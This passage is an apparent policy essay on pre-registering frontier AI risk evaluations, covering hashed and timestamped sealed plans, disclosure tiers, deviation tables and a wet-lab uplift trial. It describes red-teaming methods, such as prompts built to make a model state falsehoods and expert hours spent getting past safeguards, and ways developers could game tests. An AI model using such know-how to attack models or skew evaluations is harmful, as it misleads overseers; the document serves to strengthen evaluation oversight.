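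Under their proposal, developers would publish their assumptions where that is safe, and outside experts would review them. Development should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify its assumptions. They believe that many of the assumptions can't be justified now, so regulators who applied the rule strictly could halt much of the work on high-risk systems even if no test revealed unacceptable danger. Whether that would be a flaw in the proposal or its intended effect depends on how dangerous one thinks those systems are.

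A registry could ask for the assumptions even if it had no power to stop development. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that evaluations are probably worth doing even when the assumptions are shaky, provided nobody uses the evaluations to argue that a model is safe. Writing the assumptions down early helps because people doubt them more easily before seeing a reassuring result. In the 60-task entry, the developer could add that it assumes attackers have no better tools than its own engineers. If a better tool appeared a month after the release, everyone could see that the result no longer held.

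### How much detail is enough

An entry is too vague if two competent strangers, given the entry and the raw results, could reach different verdicts. For example, "We will measure the success rate with appropriate statistics" is too vague because one stranger might use the observed rate and the other a Wilson interval.

A specific entry also makes it easier to see what researchers left undone. *IatroBench* compares its registered plan with what the researchers did, one hypothesis at a time. For one hypothesis, they had planned a statistical test comparing the three models that ranked safest with the three that ranked least safe. They instead described the patterns they saw, having warned in the plan that six models might be too few for the test. If they had promised only to "examine differences between models", that description would have followed the plan.

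Too much detail causes other problems. PREP-Eval has 24 checklists to work through before the first filing is complete, covering software licences, staffing and the definitions of technical terms, among other things. These may well help a new team organise its work, but developers may test a model every week. If each test required 24 checklists, they would have a good reason to test less often, which would be worse for safety than a shorter form. Teams also deviate from very detailed plans in trivial ways, and a long list of trivial deviations makes a serious one harder to notice.

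The developer should therefore describe in detail the choices that could change the verdict and leave out the rest. The entry should include the confidence level, for example, but not the colour of the charts or the project manager's name. If a problem is foreseeable, a conditional rule such as "if a target machine fails twice, we will replace the task with the next one on the list" can prevent a deviation later.

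An entry for a routine test needs even less detail. A developer could register a standard protocol once and then, for each new model, file a few lines with the model's hash, the date and anything that differs from the standard. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* did much the same, applying one filed plan to six successive models. The developer would have to renew the protocol from time to time, because difficult tasks may become easy within months.

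### Open-ended red-teaming

Red-teamers often can't state a hypothesis, because they are looking for problems that nobody has thought of. NAAIMES leaves red-teaming out of its guidance, so PREP-Eval's GPT-3 case is one of the few worked plans available.

Carro and colleagues based their reconstructed plan on a 2023 study by Stephen Casper and others, who wanted prompts that would reliably make a model state obvious falsehoods. In the plan, the team has six months and enough money for at least two human judgements on each of 20,000 statements. The team aims to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to more than 70%, and will test 100 of its prompts against 100 ordinary ones. In the actual study, the team reached 74%.

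In this case, the plan set a clear number but still left gaps. If 74 of 100 completions were false, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 65% to 82%, and the plan has no rule for deciding whether that beats 70%. The plan also calls for "some diversity" in the prompts without defining it. Most of the successful prompts were about American politics or Russia. When the team stopped rewarding its prompt generator for variety, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. A team could have reached the target by repeating one good prompt 100 times, so Carro and colleagues recommend a measure of diversity for future work.

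Most red-teaming has no target, but the team can still register its effort, scope and reporting rules. For effort, it would list the number of people, their expertise, the hours they will work and the access they will have. For scope, it would name the kinds of harm it will look for and any systems it will not touch. For reporting, it would define what counts as a finding, name who will judge how serious each one is, and commit to reporting every session, including those in which nobody found anything.

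Registering the hours of expert testing lets readers interpret a failure to find anything. Suppose six experts each spend 40 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and none succeeds. If experts find such weaknesses at a steady average rate, that rate could still be as high as one every 80 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. After only ten hours without a success, it could be as high as one every three or four hours. In either case, a developer could truthfully write "expert red-teamers found no way past the safeguards". These figures are rough, since some experts are much better than others and people learn as they go, but a reader who knows the hours can at least tell a serious search from a brief one.

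The team should also commit to working all the hours it registered. Otherwise the developer could end the exercise early because the results looked good so far, or because an expert was close to finding something serious. If an expert does find something serious, the team may need to spend the remaining time on it. It can plan for this by reserving, say, a quarter of the hours for following up surprises. It can report those hours separately, since experts who start from a known weakness will find more than those who start from nothing.

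## Dating an entry and keeping dangerous details secret

Even a precise plan is of little use to outsiders if they can't tell whether the evaluator wrote it before seeing the results. The date on a file isn't proof, because anyone can change it. Publishing the plan in advance would be proof, but a plan to test what a model knows about dangerous viruses may contain details that nobody should publish. Evaluators therefore need a way to prove that a plan existed by a certain date without showing it to anyone.

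### Timestamps and hashes

An independent organisation issues a trusted timestamp by adding the time to a digital record and signing the two together. Anyone can check the signature later, and the check fails if someone has altered the record or the time. RFC 3161, an internet standard, defines the usual format.

The evaluator can keep the plan secret from the organisation by sending only its hash, the same kind of fingerprint that can identify the exact version of a model. SHA-256, a common method, turns a document of any length into 64 characters. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a document from its SHA-256 hash, or to write two documents that share one, so the evaluator can't swap in another plan later.

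A sealed entry would work like this:

1. The evaluator finishes the plan, adds a long random value and calculates the hash of the two together.
2. The timestamping organisation signs the hash and the time, and the registry publishes both. The plan stays private.
3. When the time comes to open the entry, the evaluator publishes the plan and the random value.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash again. If it matches the published one, the evaluator had exactly this plan on that date.

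The random value matters because many plans are short and predictable. Suppose the evaluator's standard form is public, and the only unknowns are the number of tasks, from 1 to 1,000, and the threshold, in whole percentages from 1 to 100. A laptop can hash all 100,000 possible plans in under a second and find the one that matches. With 128 random bits added, each plan has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible versions. A computer making a trillion guesses a second would need around ten billion billion years to try every version of a single plan. The evaluator has to keep the random value safe, because without it nobody can show that the plan matches the hash.

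By April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in browsers and operating systems that the makers had not yet fixed. That month, Anthropic's security researchers published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of telling the maker about the flaw. They concede in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that theirs "could be empty". Until someone opens a sealed entry, readers know only that its owner had some document on that date.

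### PRML

PRML is a small project for dating claims about AI tests. The descriptions of it come from its developer, C. Öztürk. In late August 2026, Öztürk reported on Manifund, a website where people pledge money to projects, that PRML had received no outside funding, and asked for $5,000 towards an independent security review.

Before a test, the user fills in a file with nine fields, including the measure, the threshold and a hash of the test data. PRML's software hashes the file and can get an RFC 3161 timestamp for it. It can also add the hash to Rekor, a public log designed so that nobody can remove a record unnoticed. In an example on the project's page on PyPI, the Python package repository, a user registers a threshold of 0.85 and the model passes with 0.934. The user then lowers the threshold in the file to 0.80, and the software reports "TAMPERED", even though the score passes at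 either threshold.

The software can only compare files character by character, so differences in formatting caused false alarms early on. Öztürk recounts in *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* that programs in Python, Rust and JavaScript wrote the number 0.000001 three different ways and so produced three hashes for the same plan. Öztürk had to specify how to write every number. A registry could avoid most such false alarms by keeping the exact file that the evaluator hashed.

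PRML's nine fields leave out most of what a risk evaluation needs, such as the elicitation, the number of attempts and the action that follows a bad result. A registry can easily fix this by hashing a full entry in the same way, but finding users may be harder. In August, Öztürk described adoption as close to zero, and plans to limit work on PRML to basic maintenance unless a paying customer, an organisation that requires it or another testing tool adopts it by February 2027. One assurance firm told Öztürk that its contracts already fix the criteria before testing. Such a contract may satisfy the client and the tester, but the public can't check it.

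### What a date cannot prove

In the funding request, Öztürk wrote that PRML "proves the bar was locked first". The newer documentation makes the narrower, correct claim that a timestamp shows the plan existed by a certain time, but not that the test took place afterwards. To be sure of the order, an outsider also has to know that nobody ran the test earlier.

Unlike a drug trial, an AI test is cheap enough to rehearse in private. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs in which Mythos Preview searched for flaws in one operating system, or under $20 a run. At that price, rehearsing the 60-task test from the last section, with ten attempts at each task, would cost less than $12,000. If the model failed, the developer could swap some tasks or raise the threshold, rehearse again until it passed, and only then register the plan. The official run would probably give a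 similar result. The timestamp would still be genuine, and the developer would have followed the registered plan exactly.

A developer can also seal several plans and open only one. For the 60-task test, it could have sealed the strict rule and the four more lenient ones as separate plans, opened one under which the model passed, and let everyone assume it had sealed no others.

Öztürk admits that PRML alone can't stop someone from running a test, keeping the plan private if they dislike the result, running the test again with different settings under a new plan, and publishing only the second plan.

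### Exposing hidden runs and hidden plans

A registry could number every plan a developer files and never delete one. A developer that opened its plan number 14 would have to explain what happened to numbers 11, 12 and 13. Öztürk suggests having an outside registrar issue the numbers. George, in *Sealed predictions*, describes a website for dated predictions that doesn't let users delete any, so they can't make many similar predictions and keep only the ones that come true.

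Some existing services lack this protection. AsPredicted, a website that gives researchers a dated copy of their plan, has no searchable list of all its plans, according to ZBW's *AsPredicted*. A reader who sees one plan there can't tell whether the researcher filed others.

Several plans for one model can be honest, because different teams may test different risks. The Center for Open Science, which runs the Open Science Framework, advises researchers who file several plans for the same data to link them. A registry could require this. But numbering the plans would miss private rehearsals, which are never filed. It could also miss plans that a developer files through a contractor, unless the registry required everyone who files to name the model's owner.

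Another remedy is to set a date by which each sealed plan must be published. A registry that holds only the hash can't enforce this, because the developer has the only copy of the plan and can claim to have lost it. George's website keeps an encrypted copy and publishes it automatically on the chosen day. The registry could also list any plan still sealed after its date as a broken commitment beside the developer's name.

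Anthropic already runs something close to a registry of sealed entries, although it lists flaws that its models have found in software, not plans for tests. On 2 November 2026 the public ledger kept by Anthropic (2026) had 7,349 entries. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each entry opens in stages:

- At first the public sees only a hash and a date.
- Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the people who maintain the software, the public can also see how severe it is.
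- When the maintainers' time to fix it runs out, Anthropic names the software and the type of flaw and normally publishes the document behind the hash.

Anthropic keeps every hash it lists and marks withdrawn entries as withdrawn. These are good rules for a registry to copy. The dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated the hash or first listed it. This may not matter much for a software flaw, but a backdated plan would defeat the purpose of registration.

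The ledger also shows why someone has to check that entries open on time. In an earlier review, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still sealed after Anthropic's stated 90-day limit. The policy allows extensions and exceptions, so it was hard to tell whether they were late. In a separate comparison, VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed only 202 as fixed. Outsiders could catch that mismatch because both figures were public.

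Run logs could expose rehearsals as well as unused plans. The testing software would record each run as it started and send a hash of the record to an outside log, so the developer couldn't leave out a run after seeing the score. Öztürk says the main technical gap in PRML is the lack of a link between a plan and its run, and asked for $13,000 to work on it. But the developer controls the model and the computers, so it can still rehearse on a machine that sends nothing to the log. An inspector would need access to the developer's records of computer use to find such runs, and a small test is easy to miss in those records.

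Finally, an outsider could write the tasks and hand them over only after the developer has filed its plan, so the developer can't rehearse with them. This is probably the strongest of the four remedies, since it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty about earlier runs. The developer can still practise on similar tasks and estimate the score, though it has less control over the result. Each set of tasks works only once, because the developer may keep a copy, and paying experts to write new ones is expensive for long hacking tasks and laboratory problems.

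In a weaker version, the registry draws a random number after the developer files and uses it to select which 60 of the developer's 240 tasks count. This stops the developer from choosing 60 tasks that suit it. But a developer that has already run all 240 knows roughly what it will score and can set the threshold to match.

### The three tiers proposed for NeurIPS

According to *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, the Open Science Framework lets researchers hide a plan for a limited period so that nobody copies their idea. Plans for testing dangerous abilities may have to stay partly secret for much longer, which makes it unclear what a developer can claim from a test the public can't examine.

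*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes rules for NeurIPS conference papers that make safety claims about the most capable general-purpose models, for example that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards are good enough. Authors would list each such claim and choose one of three levels of disclosure for it.

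| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no serious risk | Everything needed to rerun the test | As much as any ordinary result |
| Controlled | Publication is risky but confidential review is possible | The material to approved reviewers, and a summary with reasons for each redaction to the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
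| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only |

The important rule is that authors must claim less when no outsider can review their evidence. They could still mention a restricted test in their paper, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper about a model's ability to help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The main claim rests on 2,400 secret prompts, which a panel examines in confidence. The panel finds the claim adequately supported but adds caveats, including that the AI judge disagreed with most human graders in about 8% of a sample of 200 answers and that the researchers never tested the model as an agent with tools. A second claim uses a public benchmark, so anyone can check it. A third reports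 90 days of use without a worsening incident, but nobody outside can review that evidence, so it counts only as background.

Critics could object that the rule gives developers the least credit for their most sensitive work. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention live tests of whether a model can help with weapons as a case where even confidential review might be impossible. They answer that if a company can't show its evidence to anyone, readers should take that into account when they judge the claim. This is reasonable, and few tests should be impossible to review, since governments already employ people who handle weapons secrets.

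### Applying the tiers to a registry

A conference would apply the tiers to finished papers, but a registry could set the tier when the developer files the plan. Setting it then is better, because a developer who chooses the level of secrecy after seeing the result can hide an embarrassing score by claiming it is dangerous to publish.

The industry's own guidance allows for this. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the details of biology tests into those to publish, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private. The right tier for many details, including the main findings and which models the evaluators tested, can depend on the results. If a model crosses a threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk. The brief also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer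 claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. Most developers hope to make that claim, so it makes sense to insist on openness about it.

One way to divide the entries is as follows.

| Who can see it | Biology test | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at filing | Broad field, number of tasks, hours of elicitation, threshold, promised action | The same |
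| Approved reviewers | Tasks, prompts, tools, full account of the feared attack | Tasks, prompts, tools, target systems |
| Only people who can fix the problem | Specific ways to get dangerous instructions out of the model | Flaws that nobody has patched |
| Everyone, later | Results in outline, and perhaps never the tasks | Most of the entry, once maintainers have fixed the flaws and evaluators have retired the tasks |

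The last row differs because a software flaw usually stops being dangerous once people install a fix, while instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. A fixed opening date therefore suits hacking tests much better than biology tests, for which the registry might set a date for a confidential review.

Elicitation is the most awkward field, because the details that readers need could also help someone misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its experts disagreed about whether to publish these details, and that many wanted them public. It suggests that developers could instead publish the hours spent on elicitation and the general approach.

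### Gaps that point to dangerous research

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Scher worried that a registry could lead people to hazardous research even if it left that research out. If the registry covered the rest of the field, the omission would be obvious, and a novice could get ideas from it. The field is currently too disorganised for anyone to notice such an omission.

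Scher replied that this argument goes too far, because it implies that any clear overview of a research field is harmful. That weakens the worry but doesn't remove it, since some overviews are more dangerous than others. A registry of risk evaluations could mostly avoid the problem by listing sensitive tests under broad labels. An attacker would learn very little from "Biology, 200 tasks, sealed", because developers already say publicly that they test for biological risks. A title that named a particular way of altering a virus would be much worse. Sealing an entry instead of omitting it also avoids leaving a gap in the list.

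Scher pointed out that researchers should not have to publish dangerous results, but that failing to publish after registering might itself reveal too much. If developers open their entries after every reassuring result and keep them sealed after every alarming one, anyone can infer that the models in the sealed entries have dangerous abilities. The registry could reduce this risk by opening entries for every test of a given kind on the same schedule, whatever the result. If a developer delayed a release, the public would still learn the outcome, but not what the model had done.

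### Trade secrets, redaction and the key

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. An entry can reveal that a new model exists, roughly when it will come out and which tools the company uses to get the most from it. Sealing the entry can keep the model's existence and timing secret until release, after which there is little reason to hide them. The tools may deserve longer protection, but thresholds and primary outcomes are rarely trade secrets, and readers can't check the evaluation without them.

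Removing even one word from a plan changes its hash, so a developer who publishes an entry with a paragraph blacked out cannot prove that the rest is the original text. Hashing each field separately, with its own random value, solves this. The developer can then reveal the threshold while keeping the tasks secret, and readers can check that the threshold is the original.

Someone also has to decide whether a redaction is justified. Vishwarupe and colleagues would make authors give public reasons for redactions and let the reviewing panel move material to a more open tier. A registry could ask developers to label each redaction as safety-related or commercial, and have an approved reviewer confirm the label. External evaluators who work inside some of the companies could do some of this checking.

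Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a panel of five to seven people, mostly academics and staff of government AI institutes, who serve for three years. Members would have to withdraw if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, or if the company had recently funded them. They would read the material on a secure system that logs every visit, and couldn't keep copies. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the plan, which is that few people both know enough to serve and have no ties to the companies.

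Reviewing sealed entries would take too much time for volunteers, but a government could hire enough reviewers cheaply. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of the panel's time per paper and would start with at most five papers a year. By their count, 12 leading companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. If each filed one sealed entry a month, reviews at that rate would take between 5,760 and 8,640 hours a year, the work of three to five full-time people.

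A registry must also settle who can open a sealed entry without the developer's agreement. If only the developer has the text, it can refuse to release it, but if the registry also has a copy, a thief or a dishonest employee could open it early. George admits to being able to read the predictions on the website before their dates, and considers encryption that unlocks itself at a set time too immature to use.

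A registry could instead encrypt each plan and split the key into three parts, any two of which would be enough to decrypt it. The developer, the registry and a government institute would each hold one part. The developer couldn't stop the other two from opening the plan, no single holder could leak it, and a thief would have to break into two organisations. The registry and the institute could still open a plan together for a bad reason, so there would have to be rules on when they may do so, for example on the agreed date or after an accident involving the model.

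## Changing the plan and reporting the results

Evaluators rarely carry out a plan exactly as filed. A target machine fails to start, the developer sends a newer version of the model, or someone spots a mistake in the analysis. A registry that banned changes would force evaluators to run tests they knew were faulty. As *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* argues, a deviation can make a test weaker or stronger, and can also make the conclusions more valid.

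### What the evaluators knew at the time

How much a change weakens a conclusion depends mostly on what the people who made it knew about the results.

| When they changed the plan | What they could know | How to treat the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before collecting any data | Nothing from this test | As a test of the amended plan |
| After collecting data but before seeing the outcome | How the test was going, but not which conclusion the change would favour | As a planned result, with the change disclosed |
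| After seeing the outcome | Whether the change helped them | As exploratory, next to the result under the original plan |

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often five AI models recommend software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous because criminals can publish malware under the invented names. On 7 November 2026 Churilov filed a plan for checking the names against the live package registries, and then logged 20 changes to it. Thirteen came before the first check, six came after it but before any comparison between groups, and one came after the analysis. The log is a good example, but Churilov had already published three versions of the study using older package lists, and so knew roughly what the models had done before making any of the changes. The dates also come from Churilov's own records.

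Evaluators of AI models seldom have a period when they hold data but don't know the outcome, because software usually scores each run as it finishes. They can create one by hiding the scores from the people who repair machines and settle disputes about the rules. This takes almost no effort, and it makes any change during the test much easier to defend.

### Version histories and deviation tables

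A registry should keep every version of an entry and show what changed between them. AEA RCT Registry (2025), a record from a registry of social science experiments, shows that between July and September 2025 a research team removed one analysis plan and added another. The page gives the dates and a hash of each file, but it doesn't give a reason for the change, and a reader would have to compare the two documents to find out what changed.

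A dated amendment should record what a version history leaves out, such as the reason for a change and who had seen which results. It should also state the old and new rules. The Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* describes a hypothetical conscientious researcher who adds participants and removes some data before doing any analysis. He discloses this only at the end, so readers have to take his word for the order of events. If he registered each stage as he reached it, readers could check that order themselves.

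The final report also needs a deviation table, so that readers don't have to reconstruct the changes from the amendments. Willroth and Atherton (2024) offer a template in *Best Laid Plans*, with one row for each deviation. The template has a separate section for "unregistered steps", where researchers list decisions they had to make because the plan was ambiguous.

Researchers may worry that a long table of deviations will count against them. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 editors of psychology journals how deviations would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). Deviations that the researchers had reported and explained scored 3.3 on average, while unreported ones found in review scored 1.3. Only a fifth of the invited editors replied, and they were probably more interested in pre-registration than most. AI developers also answer to customers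 and regulators, who may be less forgiving.

The most useful column in a deviation table gives the result under the original plan. In *IatroBench*, for example, the researchers had planned to leave out empty answers, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sometimes returned nothing, and they gave those answers a harm score of 4. They had predicted that each model's typical score would be above 0.5. The table shows that under the registered rule, five of the six models would have met the test and GPT-5.2 would not. It also shows a bigger problem, that 540 of the 785 detailed scores came from a pilot study the plan had excluded.

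Reporting both results matters because they can support opposite conclusions. Churilov's registered plan named the share of answers that contain an invented package, but the paper leads with the share of package mentions that are invented, which allows a comparison with an earlier study. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini is the worst of the five models on that measure (5.02%) and the best on the registered one (2.15%), mainly because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the requests. Churilov reports both figures and identifies the registered one.

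### When the model changes during the study

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a RAND study by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. One was planning a cybersecurity experiment when the model under study began refusing many more requests. The developer had updated it, and the earlier version was no longer available.

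According to Paskov and colleagues, if an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison with the control group can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. They add that if participants use different versions at the same time, the comparison itself may be biased. Their interviewees' main remedy was for developers to keep a fixed version available until the study ends. Few outsiders can insist on this, which is a good reason to put it in the access agreement before filing.

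In an automated test, evaluators should never combine runs from two versions of a model. Suppose the old version solves a task in 2% of attempts and the new one in 20%, and a task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The old version would solve about 18% of tasks and the new one about 89%. If the evaluator switched versions after five attempts, the result would be about 70%, which describes neither version.

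If the developer sends a new version during a test, the evaluator should close the old entry with whatever results it has and open another. Publishing these partial results is essential, because otherwise a developer who disliked the early scores could end the test by sending a new version.

### When a new version needs a new entry

The following rule would let one standing protocol cover a series of versions without letting the developer hide any of them.

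| What changed | What the developer files |
|---|---|
| Nothing that could affect the answers, such as the model's name or price | A note in the existing entry |
| The model's files, instructions, tools or safeguards | A short entry under the standing protocol, before testing |
| The claim, tasks, minimum elicitation, scoring or threshold | A full new entry |
| Nothing in the protocol, but the developer has used the test tasks to improve the model or its safeguards | A full new entry with fresh tasks |

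The last row follows a rule in *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of an AI system that writes personalised content. The researchers limited how many times they could modify the system and kept every failed attempt. After seeing the formal test cases, they could not tune a later version on them and then present the same cases as independent evidence.

A short entry takes minutes to write, but it obliges the developer to report a result. If a developer tests ten candidate versions and releases one, the results for the other nine should stay in the registry. Readers could then see whether the developer had kept testing versions until one got a reassuring score.

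### Better methods, broken tasks and other people's AI

Halfway through a test, an engineer sometimes finds a much better way to elicit an ability. Ignoring the new method would be a mistake, since attackers may find it too. The evaluator can finish the registered test, then run the new method on unused tasks and report both scores.

For a release decision, the higher score should normally count, even if it comes from a late change to the plan. Usually a late change can't decide the main question. A test for danger is different because a late change that reveals more ability goes against the developer's interest, while one that lowers the score deserves suspicion. Counting the higher score will cause more false alarms, since it will sometimes be high by luck. A developer who suspects this can register a repeat of the test.

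Removing broken tasks can also bias the score, because people look for faults in results they dislike. An evaluator who inspects only the tasks that the model solved will remove only solved tasks, which lowers the score. A fair check covers every task or a random sample, and uses evidence other than the model's performance, such as whether a known solution still works.

In uplift studies, members of the control group may use AI when they shouldn't. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected more cheating than in drug trials, where the control group can rarely get hold of the drug. Cheating makes AI look less helpful than it is. If AI raised the success rate by 20 percentage points and a quarter of the control group secretly used it to full effect, the measured gap would be only 15 points.

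Interviewees suggested supplying locked-down laptops, keeping the groups apart and holding an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Some would then exclude the people who cheated. Excluding them from the main analysis is risky because they may be more determined or more desperate than other participants, and removing them from one group makes the groups less alike. It is safer to register a main analysis that keeps everyone in their original group, and to report the analysis without the cheats beside it.

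### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues faced several of these problems in their laboratory trial. They filed both the original plan and the later analysis plan on AsPredicted. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers. The team had registered in advance which numbers the statistician would use, so nobody could keep redrawing the groups to get a convenient split. The analysts and the staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

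The paper describes the following changes and problems, though not in a single table.

| Planned | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| A z-test to compare success rates | They used Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better | After the start, before the analysts knew who had used AI |
| One standard for passing the warm-up task | They let people move on after meeting an easier one | Day 2 |
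| A minimum yield for one intermediate milestone | They cut it to a fifth | Before anyone submitted a sample |
| A success level for the last core task | They cut it to a fifth, because limited supplies had made the original unrealistic | After the study, before the analysts knew who had used AI |
| No AI in the control group | Four of 76 admitted occasional use | Throughout; leaving them out changed no conclusion |

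During the 39-day trial, the AI group also gained access to two new models, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. This fitted the design because Hong and colleagues had defined the treatment as access to the leading models of three companies. The trial therefore tested a changing set of models, and participants had little time to use the newest ones.

The lowered success level needs the most scrutiny, because it applies to the last core task, which is part of the primary outcome, and because the team changed it after the work was over. The analysts still didn't know the group assignments, so they could not have chosen the new level to favour either group. A reader would still want to see the results under both levels.

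The change of statistical test looks trivial, but it mattered. On the primary outcome, where only nine people succeeded, both tests find nothing. On the cell-growing task, 53 of 77 people with AI succeeded and 42 of 76 without it. Fisher's test gives a 5.9% probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour. The simplest version of the z-test gives 4.2%, which is below the usual 5% line. (A common correction for small samples brings the z-test back to 5.9%, so naming the test is not always specific enough.)

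Hong and colleagues switched from the z-test because too few people had succeeded for it to be reliable. That reason fits the primary outcome better than the cell-growing task, where 95 people succeeded. They filed the change before learning who had used AI. If they had switched afterwards, critics could reasonably have accused them of burying evidence of a danger.

### What the registration lets readers conclude

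The trial's registered main analysis found no significant benefit from AI, but it would be too strong to conclude that AI did not help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. This counts against a very large benefit, such as a fivefold one, but is compatible with a doubling. The team estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

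The secondary outcomes were the success rates on individual tasks, and none differed significantly when the analysis included everyone. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the four comparisons because they considered each task a separate skill. If the comparisons were independent and AI had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%. This is a reason for caution about the significant difference in growing cells among people who attended nearly every session. Yet Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to AI "did improve" performance on this task. An exploratory analysis, in which the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, gives the claim some support, but it is stronger than the registered result justifies.

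Another exploratory finding is that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. People who never start a task also miss all its later steps, so an early lead tends to carry through. The finding is still a good reason to make partial progress a main outcome in the next study, whose plan could define the steps in advance.

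*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a public summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, is mostly careful and prominently states that the main result was not significant. But right after that result, it puts the likely effect of AI at between 0.69 and 2.4 times. Those figures match the statistical model the team devised afterwards, not the registered comparison, and the summary doesn't say which analysis they come from. The range looks narrower and more favourable to AI than the registered one.

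Gringras and Salahshoor used a method that could prevent such slips. For most of the main figures in their audit of academic AI evaluations, they registered in advance how the abstract would describe each possible range of results. A developer could do the same for its system card, which often summarizes an entire test in one sentence.

Recording what people expect also helps. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, far above the actual rate in either group. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also thought that if a future repeat found a fivefold benefit, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. That is a guess, but it links a possible result to a level of risk before anyone knows the result. One of RAND's interviewees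 recommended registering such expectations.

None of this can show that a model released in late 2026 is safe. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, since models and their users keep improving.

### Closing the entry

Each registry entry should have a fixed deadline for reporting the result, whatever it is. For an automated test, two weeks after the last run would be generous, and the deadline should never fall after the model's release. Uplift studies need longer. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data on 22 August 2025 and published on 18 February 2026, 180 days later. The registry could ask for the primary outcome within a month of the end of data collection and allow six months for the full report. A month is enough to count successes, and a developer shouldn't be able to release a model before reporting the primary outcome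 just because the full paper is unfinished.

The closing report needs the primary outcome under the registered analysis, every registered secondary outcome, the deviation table and a separate section for exploratory findings. If the details are dangerous, the evaluator can seal them and still state publicly that the test is complete.

Some studies will stop early for good reasons, such as lost funding or the developer withdrawing the model. The evaluator should state the reason, how many runs or participants had finished, and whether anyone had seen the scores. An explanation such as "priorities changed" may be less credible if the model had just solved 12 of its first 15 tasks.

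Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers about 16 studies. Nine had been published, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the unpublished share of companies' own studies could be much higher. Interviewees also complained that system cards give too little detail. One said readers often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. A link from the system card to the registered plan would give readers these details.

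The system card should therefore link to every entry for the model, including abandoned and sealed ones. The registry should also build its own list, because a developer could omit an embarrassing entry from the card. Outside evaluators may know an unreleased model only by a code name, so the developer would have to tell the registry at release which code names referred to the model. A reader could then compare the two lists, as in this invented example.

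| Status | Entries in the registry | Entries in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Results posted | 11 | 10 |
| Abandoned, with a reason | 2 | 0 |
| Still running | 1 | 1 |
| Overdue | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 12 |

Four entries are missing from the card, and one of them already has a public result. The developer may have a good explanation, such as that a test concerned a version it never released. But journalists, regulators and customers would know which four tests to ask about.

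## Who must register and what happens if they do not

Readers can compare a system card with the registry only if the developer filed its plans. Few developers will volunteer a plan for a test that might embarrass them. A registry therefore needs a rule on who has to file and for which tests, with penalties that make breaking the rule worse for a developer than following it.

### Triggers and ways around them

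Lawmakers could base the duty to register on the developer's size, the computing power used to build the model, the type of risk or how the result is used.

| Trigger | Possible rule | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Run the project through a smaller company |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | Train just below the line, then add better tools or let the model reason for longer |
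| Type of risk | Any test of biological or hacking ability | Describe a hacking test as a test of general coding |
| Use of the result | Any result that informs a release decision | Call the test informal and keep it out of the decision papers |

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. It closes two obvious gaps by counting the revenue of affiliated companies and the compute used for later training. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

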